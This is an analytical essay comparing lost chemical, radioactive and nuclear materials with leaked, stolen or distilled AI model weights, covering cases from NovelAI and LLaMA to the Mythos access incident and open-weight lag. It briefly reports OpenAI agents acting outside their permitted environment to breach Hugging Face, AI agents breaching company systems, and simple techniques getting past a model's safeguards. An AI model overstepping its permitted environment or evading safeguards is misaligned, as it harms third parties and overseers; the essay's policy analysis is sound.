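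In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The UN announced this on 3 September, so some news reports date the start of the destruction to September. The 42 bombs were empty, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Anyone who had stolen them would still have needed the chemical agent.

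Syria has also declared another production facility, two storage sites and a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents. On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, still put the number of bombs destroyed at 42, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). By Syria's count, that leaves 37 munitions from the May find. Dallafior added that a team had found more suspected weapons equipment earlier that month. Katoub doubts that Syria will ever be able to produce a completely accurate declaration.

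Something similar had already happened in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi declared his chemical weapons in 2004, and after rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government declared several hundred mustard-filled shells that he had left out. In both countries, the hidden weapons were discovered only after the government that hid them fell. Searchers could then find them because a chemical weapons programme needs buildings, staff and paperwork, and often contaminates the ground. Someone hiding a stolen copy of an AI model would leave much less behind, at least until they ran it at large scale.

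### Old shells in Iraq

Iraq made mustard and nerve agents in the 1980s and used them against Iran and its own Kurdish population. UN inspectors destroyed most of what remained after the 1991 Gulf War, but many shells stayed buried or mixed in with ordinary ammunition. When the United States invaded in 2003, it was looking for an active weapons programme. No such programme existed, but US troops repeatedly found the old shells.

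*The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American forces had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. The newspaper identified 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been injured by or exposed to mustard or nerve agent. The Pentagon then acknowledged that more than 600 service members had told military medical staff they thought they had been exposed. The true number probably lies between the two figures, because the newspaper's 24 were only the people its reporters could trace, and many of the 600 may have been mistaken.

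Most of the injured were bomb-disposal specialists or others who handled the shells without knowing what was inside. A corroded mustard shell can look much like a conventional one. In May 2004 insurgents used a sarin shell in a roadside bomb, probably without realising it was a chemical weapon. Little sarin escaped, and the two American soldiers who dealt with the bomb developed symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning but survived.

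American officials kept most of these finds secret. According to *The New York Times*, the secrecy left troops without proper warning and some of the injured without proper care. The United States also quietly bought several hundred old rockets from an Iraqi seller, which suggests that it did not assume their condition made them safe.

### Islamic State's mustard

In June 2014 Islamic State, the jihadist group then overrunning northern Iraq, captured Muthanna, the former centre of Iraq's chemical weapons programme. UN inspectors had recorded about 2,500 sarin rockets in one of the site's bunkers, which an American bomb had damaged in 1991. The capture gave a violent group willing to use chemical weapons control of a stock of them, but there is no public evidence that it ever got a usable weapon out of the bunker. American officials thought the contents were too old and too dangerous to move.

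Islamic State did use mustard agent. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN found it responsible for mustard attacks on two towns in northern Syria, Marea in August 2015 and Umm Hawsh in September 2016. In March 2016 the group fired chemical rockets at the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu, killing at least two children and injuring several hundred people.

The group appears to have made this mustard itself. Impurities in samples from Syria pointed to a cruder process than the one the Syrian government had used. An Iraqi scientist in Kurdish custody, Suleiman al-Afari, told *The Washington Post* that he had helped the group produce it in Mosul. The group may also have obtained a few old shells, since both Iraq and Syria had lost track of some. But its main advantage seems to have come from capturing a large city with laboratories, industrial supplies and trained scientists.

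### Weapons left in China and dumped at sea

When Japan surrendered in 1945, its army left chemical munitions across north-eastern China, some buried and others thrown into rivers. Japan has estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 lie at a single site, Haerbaling in Jilin province. China has put the number in the whole country as high as two million. The records are poor, and many of the soldiers who hid the munitions died without telling anyone where they were.

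On 4 August 2003, workers digging an underground car park in the city of Qiqihar unearthed five metal drums. At least one was leaking. Someone sold the drums for scrap, and lorries carried contaminated soil to other parts of the city, where children played on it. The drums held mustard agent, which can take hours to cause pain or blisters, so people went on handling them. One man died and 43 other people were injured.

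As in Goiânia, the metal was worth money and nobody recognised the contents until people fell ill. Japan paid China 300 million yen, which it described as a contribution to the costs of dealing with the drums. Japanese courts later rejected the victims' claims for damages. China says that abandoned Japanese weapons have killed or injured more than 2,000 people since the war. That total is hard to check because it covers decades in which rural hospitals may not have recognised mustard burns or kept records of them.

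Other armies dumped chemical weapons at sea. After the Second World War, the Allies sank about 40,000 tonnes of German chemical munitions in the Baltic, much of it near the Danish island of Bornholm. Crews sometimes threw munitions overboard before reaching the assigned area, so charts of the dump sites are unreliable. Mustard agent can survive for decades on a cold seabed, in lumps with a hardened skin.

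Some chemical weapons left in the sea have injured people years later. In 1955 a corroded barrel washed up on a beach at Darłówko in Poland, and its contents injured 102 children from a summer camp. In January 1997 a Polish fishing crew hauled up a lump of mustard agent that looked like clay, and four of them needed hospital treatment. In 1943 a German air raid sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs off Bari in southern Italy, and doctors recorded more than 200 injured fishermen there over the following half-century.

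The United States dumped chemical weapons off its own coasts until 1970, and shells brought up by clam boats burned fishermen off New York in 2010 and off New Jersey in 2016. Such injuries are rare given the amount of chemical agent on the seabed, and no attacker is known to have salvaged any of it. The dumping was meant to end the danger permanently, but it left later governments with weapons they could not guard or fully map.

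### Aum Shinrikyo made its own

The deadliest chemical attacks by a non-state group in Japan used sarin the group had made itself, not lost weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, recruited young scientists and had them make the sarin. In June 1994 its members released some in the city of Matsumoto. Seven people died at the time and an eighth died in 2008. On 20 March 1995 they released more on five Tokyo subway trains. That attack killed 14 people, including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. More than 5,000 people sought medical help, though many had mild symptoms or none.

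Perfect custody of every government's stockpile would not have prevented either attack, because the sarin was not stolen from one. As in Syria, contaminated soil revealed the programme. Police found sarin residue near an Aum compound in late 1994, but they were still preparing to raid the group when it attacked the subway.

Aum's record also shows why stockpiles are still worth guarding. The group had trained chemists, plenty of money and years to work, and it reportedly spent about $30 million on a plant that never produced sarin on the planned scale. The sarin it used on the subway was impure and hastily made. With a stolen military stock, it could have skipped most of that work and probably killed many more people. Similarly, protecting a model's weights doesn't stop others from training a comparable model, but it does make them bear the full cost of training.

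## Which AI models and devices have already left their owners' control?

The weights of models from at least three AI companies have spread across the public internet without permission: NovelAI's developer in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. None of the companies appears to have recovered all the copies, and Mistral did not try. OpenAI and Anthropic have since had several security failures, but there is no public evidence that an outsider took the weights of their best models. Outsiders have more often misused hosted models or trained rival models on their answers, which is much easier than stealing weights.

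### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Anlatan, a small American company, runs NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and drawing pictures with AI. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator that was unusually good at drawing anime characters. On 6 October an intruder got into the company's code repositories, and a package of its files was soon circulating as a torrent, which users download directly from one another.

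The company said at first that the leak contained software and source code, but its later complaints show that model weights had also leaked. On 12 November it told Google that people were using online notebooks to distribute leaked "checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The text of two such complaints appears in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The complaints link to entries in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, and are consistent with what the company told GitHub, a code-sharing site, later that month, although one participant dismissed the thread as spam.

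In that notice, which GitHub (2022) published, Anlatan complained that a user was distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. Anlatan named one repository and 23 copies that other users had made. It had to list every copy separately because GitHub treats each as a distinct repository.

Even a fully successful complaint would have removed only code and download links from GitHub. The weights were on other sites and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. Hobbyists began merging the leaked weights with those of other models, which can be as simple as averaging two sets of numbers. Many of the anime generators that became popular over the next year were probably derived from the leak. Anlatan could recognise its own file, but a merged model was a new file that contained only part of Anlatan's work.

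NovelAI's generator was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which its developers published for free download in August 2022. According to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 314*, Stable Diffusion had reportedly leaked on the anonymous message board 4chan before its release. The developers were about to publish it anyway, so they lost little beyond control of the timing.

Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, leaked without any known break-in. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, someone posted a torrent of the whole package on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The package held four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. The leak presumably began with a copy Meta had given to an approved researcher.

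By 4 March one user was running the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. An expensive gaming card has that much memory. Within another week a programmer had released software that ran the model on a laptop.

Copies of Meta's first Llama model appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. At least one GitHub repository went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak, but it stood by its policy of sharing models with approved researchers. In July 2023, it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. By then, it had little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the first version, which are still easy to find.

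Mistral, a French developer, lost a model through a customer. On about 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models and performed surprisingly well. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it.

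Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, storing its weights less precisely so that the model would run on cheaper hardware. Another user soon converted it to a full-size version, which could not restore the lost precision but made the model easier to train further. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. They were still up when VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* appeared.

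Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the company had better ones coming. A developer whose leaked model could help someone build a weapon would have much more reason to worry, but hardly any more ways to respond.

### Break-ins and near misses

The theft of NovelAI's model looks like a counterexample to the statement by Bengio and colleagues that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, said that an outsider had broken in, and it later complained to GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that someone was distributing its model. The statement is easier to defend if it covers only the most capable models. It comes from a passage about closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, whereas NovelAI's was adapted from a free one. It is harder to say whether the LLaMA and Miqu leaks were thefts,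 because the people who leaked those models probably had legitimate access to a copy.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It initially found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 in *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). But on 9 November it announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were passwords and similar keys.

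林 describes the incomplete models as weights and says that the intruder accessed them, but doesn't say whether the intruder kept a copy or whether an incomplete model would have been any use. In a second breach, on 24 October, someone reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. One affected customer, the software company Notion, heard about the problem on 2 November, disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its data there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that intruders might already have accessed customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

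Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had two accidental leaks in March 2026. In the first, it left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a system that anyone with some technical knowledge could query without logging in (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic thought posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The company said they did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

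Days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. This software surrounds the model, gives it instructions for using other tools and sets some limits on its behaviour. The leak did not expose the model's weights, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). A security researcher quoted in the article thought the code might still help a sophisticated attacker understand how Anthropic deploys its models and look for ways around their safeguards.

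Anthropic largely failed to contain the code. GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations after a copyright request from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. But a programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed available. Anthropic later narrowed its request to 96 copies because the original had affected more accounts than the company intended, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data*.

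Source code seems to leak more often than weights, probably because many more employees need it on their own machines. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, also lost some source code. The company said the code was mostly outdated and the incident happened in November 2025, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

Two more scares occurred in October 2026. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026).

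In the other case, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outsiders who test its security. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

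The evidence that the weights did not leak in these cases comes largely from the companies themselves. Their statements are plausible, since a company has good reason to guard its weights more closely than its salary records or blog drafts. But Fireworks also reported at first that nobody had touched its customers' models, and took about five weeks to correct this.

### Cutting off access to a hosted model

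In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A handful of people in a private online chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was online. They had reportedly used it ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. There is no indication that the group obtained the model's weights.

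David Lindner, a security executive, argued that if a random chat group could get in, China must have done so already. This is a guess, and nobody has published evidence for it. He had a stronger argument that some unauthorised use was close to inevitable, because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access.

Anthropic could end this kind of misuse because the group never had a copy of the model. Someone who uses a hosted model sends each question to the developer's servers with a credential, such as a password or a digital key. The servers check the credential, run the model and send back an answer. If the developer cancels the credential, the user keeps the old answers but gets no new ones. Someone with a downloaded copy runs the model on their own computer, so the developer never receives their questions and can't refuse them.

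Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install one. Someone who wants to misuse the model has a reason to keep the unfixed version.

Both Mythos and Miqu got out through outsiders the developer had trusted. Mistral's customer had a copy of the file, so one employee could release it permanently, but Anthropic's partners had access only to a service, which an insider could share until Anthropic found out and closed it. This is a strong reason for developers to host dangerous models themselves when they want outsiders to test them.

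Closing the access still depends on somebody noticing the misuse. Google's security researchers have described criminals who hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, a practice they call "LLMJacking" (an LLM is a large language model). Greig reports that the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These victims received a bill, whereas the owner of stolen weights doesn't get one when the thief runs them on their own hardware.

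In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted environment and breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A lost bomb or shell cannot take actions like these.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

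Anthropic had already accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to do this to Claude, as OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records. In February 2026 it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000, roughly 1%, to DeepSeek.

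In talks with the United States in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about distilling someone else's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the answers to build competitors, and opening thousands of accounts under false pretences suggests that whoever did it knew the developer would object.

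It is much less clear how much capability the Chinese companies gained. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Measuring the gain would require training the same model again without the American models' answers and comparing the two versions. Only the companies could do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

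Experiments on distillation suggest that how much of a model an outsider can copy depends heavily on what the outsider can see. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's own. But the models had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge.

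DeepSeek got far better results in January 2025 by including the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning in the training examples. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

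American developers usually hide their models' full reasoning, partly to prevent this kind of copying, so an outsider usually has less to work with than DeepSeek had with its own model. The outsider also needs chips, engineers and a capable model to train. Distillation is therefore more like using a sample of a nerve agent to work out how to make it than like stealing a loaded shell. It can save a competent developer a lot of work, but someone with no AI expertise would get little out of it. The American official's view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek in particular, although DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models, or accounts that Anthropic didn't detect.

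Distillation can also leave a developer unable to revoke access to its model's abilities. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. If one of those models picked up an ability from Claude, everyone who downloads it gets that ability too, and nobody can revoke their copies.

### Captured drones and a delivery to Los Alamos

Both sides in Ukraine lose drones constantly, and some of the drones now carry chips for running AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and choose targets by itself. Examiners identified a Chinese-made minicomputer in it, built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a commercial module for running AI models on small devices. They found only one satellite-navigation module and concluded that the drone probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with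 stored pictures of the ground. Investigators had earlier found an older Jetson module in Russia's Lancet drones.

Public accounts of these examinations mostly cover the parts and where they came from, with little about the software. Tracing the parts helps Ukraine press other governments to cut off the supply. There seems to be no public account of either side extracting a model from a captured drone and reusing it, though an intelligence agency that managed this would have good reason to keep it secret.

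The model on a captured drone might not be worth much to the captor. Models that recognise vehicles in video can be small, and good ones are free to download. Learning what the drone fails to recognise might be more useful, because an army could use that to disguise its vehicles.

A designer who expects to lose drones can encrypt their storage, so that anyone who removes the memory chip finds only scrambled data. The key is hard to protect because the drone needs it to unscramble the model's weights, and nobody is on board to type in a password. A common solution is to lock the key inside the processor and allow the processor to run only software that the maker has approved. A well-equipped laboratory with no time limit may still be able to extract the key, or to read the weights while the model is running.

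The drone can also erase its key if it detects a crash or loses contact for too long. Erasing a short key takes a fraction of a second and makes the whole encrypted file useless. This safeguard is a milder version of a warhead's active protection system. But a crash may cut the power before the drone erases the key, and a system that erases keys too readily will disable drones when the enemy has only jammed their radio link.

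Even a crew on board may fail to destroy secret equipment before losing control of it. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the secret equipment and files on board, partly with an axe, but a later US inquiry found that they had little training for this and left much of the material intact.

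Every drone of a given type may carry the same model, so one failed erasure could give the enemy the model used in all of them, whereas finding an intact chemical shell gives it only that shell. If erasure works 99% of the time and failures are independent, an army that captures 100 of the drones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one with a readable model.

Large models normally stay in data centres, but in 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of one by hand to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory wanted to run the model on Venado, a supercomputer that it moved to a classified network. Users of such a network cannot simply connect to OpenAI's servers, so the laboratory needed its own copy of the weights.

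Hand delivery keeps the file off the internet, and a courier who lost the drive would probably notice quickly. In that respect it resembles moving plutonium. But when the Army signed for plutonium from Los Alamos in 1945, the scientists no longer had the material. OpenAI kept its own copy of the weights, so after the delivery two organisations had to guard the same model. OpenAI also gave up the ability to shut the model down remotely, as it can for ordinary customers, because it cannot reach the classified network.

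## Do lost materials decay, and do lost models?

Some lost materials become much weaker with time, but bomb material hardly changes over a human lifetime. A stolen AI model's file does not weaken either, but the thief's advantage over everyone else shrinks because models of similar ability usually become free to download within months.

### Radioactive decay

An unstable atom is as likely to decay this year as in any other year, however old it is, so a radioactive sample loses the same share of its atoms every year. The half-life, as EPA's *Radionuclides* explains, is the time in which half of the radioactive atoms decay. If a substance has a half-life of T years, then after t years:

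share left = (1/2)^(t/T)

Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.271 years, so ten years is about 1.9 half-lives, and the fraction left is (1/2)^1.9, or about 0.27. The table below shows the same calculation for other substances, with half-lives from DOE's *Radionuclide nomenclature*.

| Substance | Typical use | Half-life | Left after 10 years | Time until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | Cancer treatment | 5.27 years | 27% | 35 years |
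| Tritium | Boosting warheads | 12.28 years | 57% | 82 years |
| Caesium-137 | Cancer treatment, industrial gauges | 30.17 years | 79% | 200 years |
| Plutonium-239 | Bombs | 24,100 years | 99.97% | 160,000 years |
| Uranium-235 | Bombs | 704 million years | All but one atom in 100 million | 4.7 billion years |

Radioactive materials that burn people who pick them up tend to decay quickly. A short half-life means that more atoms decay each second, and those decays produce the harmful radiation. A nuclear bomb gets its energy from splitting atoms, so its material can be nearly stable and still work. When plutonium-239 does decay, it turns into uranium-235, which is also bomb material. Plutonium also contains some plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years according to the NRC's *What is Plutonium?*, but its decay does not make the rest unusable.

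Even the faster-decaying sources usually decay too slowly to protect the people who find them. In the 15 days between the theft in Goiânia and the alarm, the caesium lost less than 0.1% of its strength, and about 41% of it remains today. Iridium-192 has a half-life of about 74 days and loses 97% of its strength in a year, but the iridium capsule lost in Morocco in 1984 was still lethal when the labourer found it.

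A source can also start out so strong that it is still lethal after most of it has decayed. In 2000, scrap collectors in Samut Prakan, Thailand, opened an old cancer-treatment machine whose cobalt had decayed to less than a tenth of its original strength, and three people died.

### Why a warhead needs maintenance

A warhead becomes unreliable long before its plutonium decays away. Many designs contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases extra neutrons during the explosion, which split more of the plutonium or uranium. About 5.5% of tritium decays each year. *Tritium Stewardship*, from Savannah River National Laboratory, describes how technicians periodically replace the gas reservoirs and send the old ones back for unloading.

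The military also has to replace other parts, including the neutron generators that help start the chain reaction. The conventional explosive, plastics and other organic components age, and the uranium and plutonium can corrode. NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, lists all of these, along with plutonium ageing, as things that can affect reliability.

The plutonium core, called the pit, ages mainly through damage to the metal. Each decaying atom throws out a helium nucleus and recoils, which knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. JASON (2026), an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, defines a pit's lifetime as the time until ageing removes too much of the weapon's performance margin. The panel concluded in 2006 that most types would last at least 100 years, and its new study found them "aging slowly", according to Arms Control Association's *Scientists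 Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* puts the age of most American pits at 30 years or more, so on the 2006 estimate they have decades left.

In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, said that the Russian armed forces could not account for more than 100 suitcase-sized nuclear bombs. Russian officials denied it, and none has turned up. If such bombs exist and use tritium, a reservoir that was filled in 1997 and has not been refilled would now hold about a fifth of its original gas.

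Neglect makes a warhead less reliable, which is some comfort. But armies require a warhead to work almost every time and at close to full force, while a terrorist might accept much worse odds and a much smaller explosion. Neglect also doesn't spoil the plutonium, the warhead's most valuable ingredient, so a thief with enough skill could take it out and try to build something else with it.

### Chemical breakdown

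Chemical agents have no fixed half-life, because they break down by reacting with water, metal or their own impurities. Sarin reacts with even small amounts of water, producing acids that corrode the container and speed up the breakdown of what remains. Pure sarin therefore lasts much longer. The United States stored well-made sarin for decades, whereas much of Iraq's was impure and began to spoil within months or a few years.

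Spoiled sarin can still be dangerous. *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that some of the sarin recovered in Iraq was still up to 25% pure, well over a decade after Iraq made it. The shell that poisoned two American soldiers in 2004 was a binary shell, which keeps two less poisonous ingredients apart until someone fires it. Neither ingredient spoils the way finished sarin does.

Mustard lasts much longer because it barely dissolves in water, and it has to dissolve before it can react quickly. Lumps on the seabed form a hardened skin because the outer layer reacts first, and the skin then protects the agent inside. A sealed steel container may hold hardly any water for the mustard to react with. The drums that injured people in Qiqihar had been in the ground for at least 58 years, and the Belgian army still dismantles gas shells from the First World War. Some other agents, such as lewisite,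 contain arsenic, which stays poisonous after their molecules break down.

Rust makes an old chemical shell less useful to an attacker, who could not safely fire or even move it. It also makes the shell more likely to leak on a builder or a fisherman.

Lost iridium, cobalt, tritium and badly made nerve agents decay on a useful timescale. Caesium takes a century or more, and mustard, plutonium and highly enriched uranium last too long for decay to help. A stolen model does not decay either, but governments already face this problem with the materials they have worried about most.

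### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Disks fail, but whoever holds a lost model can make exact copies of its files and check them with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 work as well now as they did then. Few people would bother to steal them today, though, because far better models are free.

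LLaMA has lost relative advantage, meaning how much more a model can do than anything the public can download. Its absolute capability, what it can do in itself, has not changed. The open-weight lag, the time until a downloadable model matches the best closed one, roughly measures how long the advantage lasts.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about three months overall. He measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until the next strong open-weight release, then drops.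 Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on tests of hacking skill in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared this with 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. They warned that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

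The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag with earlier models. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a model nearly seven months older. Closed models may have a larger lead in long operations than in isolated skills, but the institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

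If downloadable models lag closed ones by three months overall, a thief who copies a closed model on the day of its public release has something better than any downloadable model for about three months, or six to seven months if the purpose is hacking. A thief who copies the same model two months after release has only about one month of general advantage left.

Stealing an unreleased model gives a longer advantage, because public models first have to catch up with it and then open-weight models have to catch up with them:

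duration of advantage = lead over public models + open-weight lag

If the unreleased model is four months ahead of anything public, the advantage lasts about seven months overall and ten to eleven in cybersecurity. Four months is realistic for some models. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon only two weeks before everyone else. Developers seldom reveal when an internal model first reached a given level, so outsiders usually have to guess how long the lead is. A rival can also end the lead by releasing an equally good model while the stolen one is still unreleased.

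Someone who steals a publicly available model gains no lead over the developer's customers, but can use it without safeguards or monitoring. Downloadable models offer the same freedom, so they are the right comparison when judging how much the theft helps someone planning misuse.

### If open-weight models fall further behind

The lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on an index from the same testing company that Raschka used. It was longest with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. With a 9.8-month lag, the unreleased model in the example would keep its advantage for nearly 14 months.

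The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

The lag between open and closed models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's analysis, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so the overall lag would have been about six months without the Chinese releases. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the best downloadable model would stay as it is now, and a better stolen model would keep its advantage over it indefinitely. Newer closed models would still overtake the stolen one, which would help defenders who had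 access to them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and companies could well stop giving away expensive models that earn them too little.

A developer can also publish a model but hold back a dangerous skill. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If every developer did this and the reduction survived later fine-tuning, a stolen model could keep its advantage in hacking long after losing its advantage in other areas. But that advantage would end if even one capable developer released a model without reducing the skill. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques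 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

### Old models can improve

Whoever holds a stolen model can make it more capable, but the sum above assumes that it stays unchanged. Bengio and colleagues report that AI's gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including further training for particular tasks and more computing time for each answer. Someone with the weights can use any of these techniques, including ones that researchers publish years after the theft.

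Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a model can improve in a few months. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In a ranking that scores models by how much better than average they do in real users' sessions, Moonshot's model rose from 0.9% above average to 5.1% (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Moonshot also changed part of the model's architecture, so training may not explain the whole gain.

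Few thieves could repeat this, because Moonshot used a great deal of computing power and has a skilled staff. A state might manage it. A small group could more easily connect the model to better tools, such as software that lets it run code and check its own work, or let it work on a problem for longer. The cost of that extra running time is falling.

A thief who improves a stolen model may still lose their lead, because everyone else can apply the same techniques to downloadable models. To stay ahead, the thief must improve the stolen model at least as fast as open-weight developers improve theirs. But the stolen model can become more capable even as its advantage disappears, whereas a stolen radioactive source is strongest on the day of the theft.

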